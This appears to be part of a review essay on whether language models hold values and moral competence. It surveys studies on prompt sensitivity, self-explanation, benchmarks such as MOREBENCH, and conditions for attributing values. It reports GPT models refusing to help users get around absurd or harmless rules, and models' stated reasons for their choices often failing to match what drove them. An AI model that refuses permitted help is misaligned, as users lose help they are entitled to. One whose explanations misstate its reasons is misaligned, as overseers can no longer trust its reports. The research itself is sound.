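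Others see only patterns that the prompt produces, with no motive behind them. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns of "measurement phantoms", statistical patterns that researchers mistake for psychological ones. For instance, a model may agree both that it is an extrovert and that it is an introvert. Lin cites a demanding standard from Borsboom and colleagues (2004), under which a test measures an attribute only if the subject has it and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. He doesn't claim that every pattern is a phantom.

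On this reading, consistency should not carry over to questions of a different form. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature review from Lazar's MINT Lab, cites a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues that fits this prediction. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered consistently within each of two moral questionnaires, one on abstract values and one on concrete cases. But the abstract answers explained only 1–10% of the variation in the concrete ones, compared with 17–38% for people.

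The regularities reading would be hard to defend if changing one internal state altered choices in tasks that look different but involve the same value. Sun and Zhang came fairly close to showing this, since their steering vector changed both gifts of money and cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. But the vector came from instructions to act altruistically, so the result also fits the character reading.

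The last reading treats "value" as shorthand for a stable disposition. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, borrow a similar approach to belief from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. On his view, whether a system believes something depends on stable patterns in its behaviour rather than on its architecture. Applied to values, "the model values fairness" is a prediction about how the model will act in some range of situations. The claim is more useful if the range is wide and the predictions are accurate, and it requires no theory of motives.

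On this reading, a disposition that predicts only behavior on the test itself is not worth calling a value. The altruism that Abels and colleagues measured in short tasks came close to this, because it failed to predict how models without an assigned character would play games. A more serious problem for this reading would be two models that behaved alike in every known situation but differently in a new one, for reasons that only examining their internal workings could have revealed. A defender could correctly reply that their dispositions had differed all along, but this would not have helped anyone choose between the models beforehand.

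### Can a model name what drives its choice?

Researchers could settle some of these questions more easily if models could report their own priorities. Freedman and Toni tested whether they can, using GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without reasoning. The models chose between two imaginary drugs, policies or software tools, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on all four attributes. The model had to name the attribute that mattered most to its choice.

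For each model and subject, Freedman and Toni used the choices in 400 problems to estimate how heavily each attribute weighed. If *p* is the probability of choosing option A, their formula is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*d*₁ + *β*₂*d*₂ + *β*₃*d*₃ + *β*₄*d*₄,

where each *d* is the number of levels by which A is better than B on one attribute. Suppose that efficacy has a weight of 1.2, safety 1.0 and durability 0.5, and that *β*₀ is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and durability and one level worse on safety, and the drugs are equal on adherence. The sum is 1.2 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.7, so the model should choose A about 67% of the time. Efficacy contributes most to that choice, and Freedman and Toni would call it the driver.

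On 100 new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the attribute a model named matched the one inferred to have driven its choice only 61.0% of the time. Asking the model in a separate conversation to score how decisive each attribute was gave a similar match rate (61.3%).

The 61% agreement understates how well the models explained themselves. Freedman and Toni defined the driver as the attribute that best supports the choice their formula predicts. In the fifth of cases where the model chose the other option, a sensible reason for its choice could not match the driver. Leaving those cases out raises the agreement to roughly 76%. But guessing would also produce many matches, because the chosen option is often better on only one or two attributes. If all ratings were equally likely, a model that named one of those attributes at random would match about 60% of the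 time. By this estimate, the models' explanations were better than guesses but closed less than half the gap between guessing and perfect agreement.

The named attribute differed from the inferred one in 42% of cases when the two largest contributions were nearly equal, but in 11% when one was clearly larger. Reasoning improved the match for every model except Ministral, whose reasoning version was a separately trained model.

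Freedman and Toni also removed attributes from the prompt in three of their set-ups. In 314 cases where the named and inferred attributes differed, removing the inferred attribute changed the choice 59% of the time, and removing the named one changed it 36% of the time. The model's choices were thus a better guide to what mattered than its explanation. Freedman and Toni conclude only that models have weak, local priorities, because they did not test whether these priorities extend beyond choices between two artificial options.

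The timing of an explanation can also matter. MINT Lab describes a study by Samway and colleagues (2025) of 640 trolley problems and more than 50 models. Reasoning that models wrote before a verdict appealed more to duties, while explanations given afterwards appealed more to consequences. A researcher testing whether a model is a consequentialist could therefore get a different answer depending on whether the model gives its reasons before or after its verdict.

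### Acceptable answers and moral competence

Even a well-reasoned answer may be an imitation. This problem is central to *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Haas and colleagues published in Nature in February 2026. UAB Reporter (2026), published by co-author Joshua May's university, explains their distinction between moral performance and moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

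Haas and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling whether a model's answer responds to the relevant considerations or only imitates answers that do. A model that has read many thoughtful answers can write another without responding to the details of the case. Familiar test questions are especially poor at exposing this because the model may have seen them in training. They therefore propose adversarial tests, designed to make an imitator fail, and confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence that the relevant considerations drive the answer.

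Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes an adversarial case in which a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The case resembles incest but has different ethical implications. Moore and Gottlieb's *Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford course slides, develops it into a matched pair. In one version, the father donates through a licensed clinic, and everyone involved knows and consents. In the other, he insists on sex with his son's wife and asks her to hide it. A model that reacts to the resemblance to incest might condemn both, while one that responds to consent and deception should distinguish them. The case has appeared in a journal, news reports and teaching material, so it will probably be less useful for testing future models.

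Moral choices also depend on many considerations at once, which Haas and colleagues call moral multidimensionality. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually acceptable as part of planning a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want tests that change both relevant and irrelevant details. If a model condemns a lie in 90% of trials, but in only 20% when the lie protects a surprise party and 88% when only the day changes, it is responding to something relevant. If the figures were 90%, 60% and 65%, the relevant change would have had hardly more effect than the irrelevant one.

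The third difficulty is pluralism. Moral standards vary between cultures and between areas of life, so a test that accepts only one answer may penalise other reasonable answers. Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Existing research rarely allows for such variation. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that 52 compared models' judgements with a reference answer, while only ten assessed whether they were reasonable.

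A student quoted in Moore and Gottlieb's slides asks whether people could meet this standard. Many probably could not, since people also repeat moral opinions they have never examined. But a person who handles an unfamiliar case well has probably not read hundreds of discussions of similar ones, so the same answer is better evidence of competence in a person than in a model. May doubts that current models are morally competent, but he also says that researchers lack tests for this capacity, which makes it equally difficult to show that models don't have it.

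### Noticing what matters

Most dilemmas don't test whether a model can work out which facts matter, because the writer has already selected them. A trolley problem contains little except the morally important facts. Snoswell and colleagues counted only one paper out of 69 that made models pick out the relevant details from unfiltered information, and only three that tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information. If a user asks whether to report a colleague, for example, a competent adviser might first ask what the colleague did.

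Kilov and colleagues (2025) tested both abilities in *Discerning What Matters*. They assessed whether a model identified the relevant features of a case, weighed them, connected them to moral reasons, reached a coherent judgement and noticed what information was missing. Human judges compared the answers of models and people without knowing which were which.

On standard stories, the models generally did better than people without training in ethics, and GPT-4o was significantly better on four of the five measures, according to MINT Lab. Kilov and colleagues then wrote new stories in which the relevant facts were scattered among irrelevant ones and the wording gave no moral cues. On these, several models did significantly worse than people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much worse at identifying relevant features than it had been on the standard stories.

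Lazar, who worked on the study, now thinks its twelve cases were too few. His group has since generated 1,000 cases and added irrelevant details, chat transcripts and other distractions. Models picked out much the same features with or without these distractions, and Lazar writes that the problem seems "basically" solved for short texts. He adds that the test may be too easy, although a very small model failed it.

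The new test also measures something slightly different. It compares a model's answer on the noisy story with its own answer on the clean one, so a model that overlooked the same important fact both times would still score well. The studies' different results could come from better models, easier distractions or this change in scoring. Testing recent models on the original stories would help separate these explanations.

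### Scoring the reasoning

The benchmark *MOREBENCH* (Chiu et al., 2025) scores a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each of its 1,000 scenarios. The criteria include identifying the relevant considerations, explaining how they interact and avoiding harmful advice. In one scenario, a friend has prepared an unappealing meal as a sign of affection, and the user asks whether to force it down.

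Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. A response scores 100 if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight, and 0 if it does the opposite. If the weights are 3, 2, 1 and −3, a response that meets the first two criteria, misses the third and avoids the fourth earns 8 of the 9 available points, for a score of 89. A language model classifies each criterion as met or unmet.

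To check that the criteria didn't favour one conclusion, Chiu and colleagues had experts write good arguments for both sides of 30 dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, not a significant difference. The benchmark can therefore reward good reasoning for either conclusion.

MINT Lab reports that models met, on average, 41.5% of the criteria for logical reasoning and 77.5% of those for avoiding harm. It infers that models have learned to sound inoffensive without the reasoning that would justify their answers. The gap reflects less badly on the models than it seems to, because a response can avoid harmful advice by saying little, but it must state a connection between two considerations to get credit for it.

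Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) introduce the benchmark in *MoReBench*, a post for the data company Scale AI, and claim that models do not fundamentally understand the values people project onto them. Scores on such criteria can't show whether this is true, because a model may mention every relevant consideration and then choose for another reason, as the mismatches in Freedman and Toni's study suggest.

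Lazar argues that the benchmark makes frontier models look worse than they are. The best models scored around 60–70%, which is hard to interpret without knowing how people would score. The expert arguments from the check on bias, which scored 0.53 and 0.55, offer a rough comparison. If those scores are on the same scale, the best models did better than the experts. But the experts wrote only about 500 words each, and longer responses have more chances to meet a criterion.

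Lazar and Menghang Zhu then had models write the criteria, using the instructions the human experts had received. Models scored as high as 89% against these criteria. A model might do well here simply because its answers mention the same things that other models include in their criteria. Scores also rose significantly when the researchers removed ambiguities from the human criteria, which is better evidence that some of the original failures were due to unclear marking.

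On this basis, Lazar thinks that current models probably reason about moral questions better than the median person, at least when the question is a short text. This seems plausible for the best models with reasoning switched on, and many findings of poor moral reasoning concern older or smaller models. He distinguishes the ability to recognise moral reasons from the disposition to act on them. His group has mostly not tested the disposition. Snoswell and colleagues hold that models' moral understanding is far better than their moral behaviour.

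"Blind Refusal" (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) illustrates the difference. Users asked models for help getting around a rule. Some of the rules were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, and breaking them would harm nobody. In control cases, the model had good reason to refuse. GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. Grok also treated the conditions much alike, but it tended to help. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better. Lazar blames post-training rather than a lack of ability. If he is right, the GPT models could probably have explained why a rule was absurd while refusing to help users get around it.

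### Conditions for attributing a value

Each way in which a pattern of answers can mislead suggests a condition that a claim about a model's values should meet. For the claim that a model values fairness, there are four:

1. Stability under rewording: the model's choices stay much the same when a researcher changes the labels, the order of the options or the story without changing what is at stake. Otherwise the choices may belong to one prompt.
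2. Agreement across tasks: the model also favours fair outcomes in tasks where the fair answer looks different, such as a dictator game that multiplies gifts.
3. Prediction of conduct: the researcher uses the answers to predict what the model will do when it acts for somebody, and these predictions are better than assuming that it will behave like the average model. Consistent preferences are not enough, since they may fail to act as incentives.
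4. Sensitivity to relevant reasons: the model's choices change when a fact that bears on fairness changes. If one of two people did all the work, a model that still splits their pay evenly needs a reason for doing so.

Researchers have to test the first and last conditions together, because a model that always gives the same answer meets the first, and one that answers erratically can seem to meet the last. Only a model that responds more to relevant changes than to irrelevant ones passes both tests. Prompt sensitivity is therefore evidence against a value to the extent that it obscures the model's response to relevant changes.

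Lin argues that more ambitious claims require stronger evidence. A claim about a disposition must meet the first three conditions within a stated range of situations. To attribute a utility function, a researcher would also have to show that improving an option never makes the model choose it less often. A pattern attributed to the assistant's character should hold across many situations and change when the model plays someone else. A claim of moral competence requires evidence that the relevant considerations cause the choice, which researchers can gather by removing them one at a time, as Freedman and Toni did with the attributes of drugs.

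A model that only partly meets the conditions can still justify a narrower claim. Suppose a company's purchasing agent offers suppliers an equal share of the savings from a deal, across many prompt wordings and in real negotiations, and offers more to a supplier who bore most of the cost. The company can reasonably say that this agent favours fair deals with suppliers under its current instructions. To say that the underlying model values fairness, the company would need to see similar behaviour under other instructions, including some that reward the agent for driving a hard bargain.
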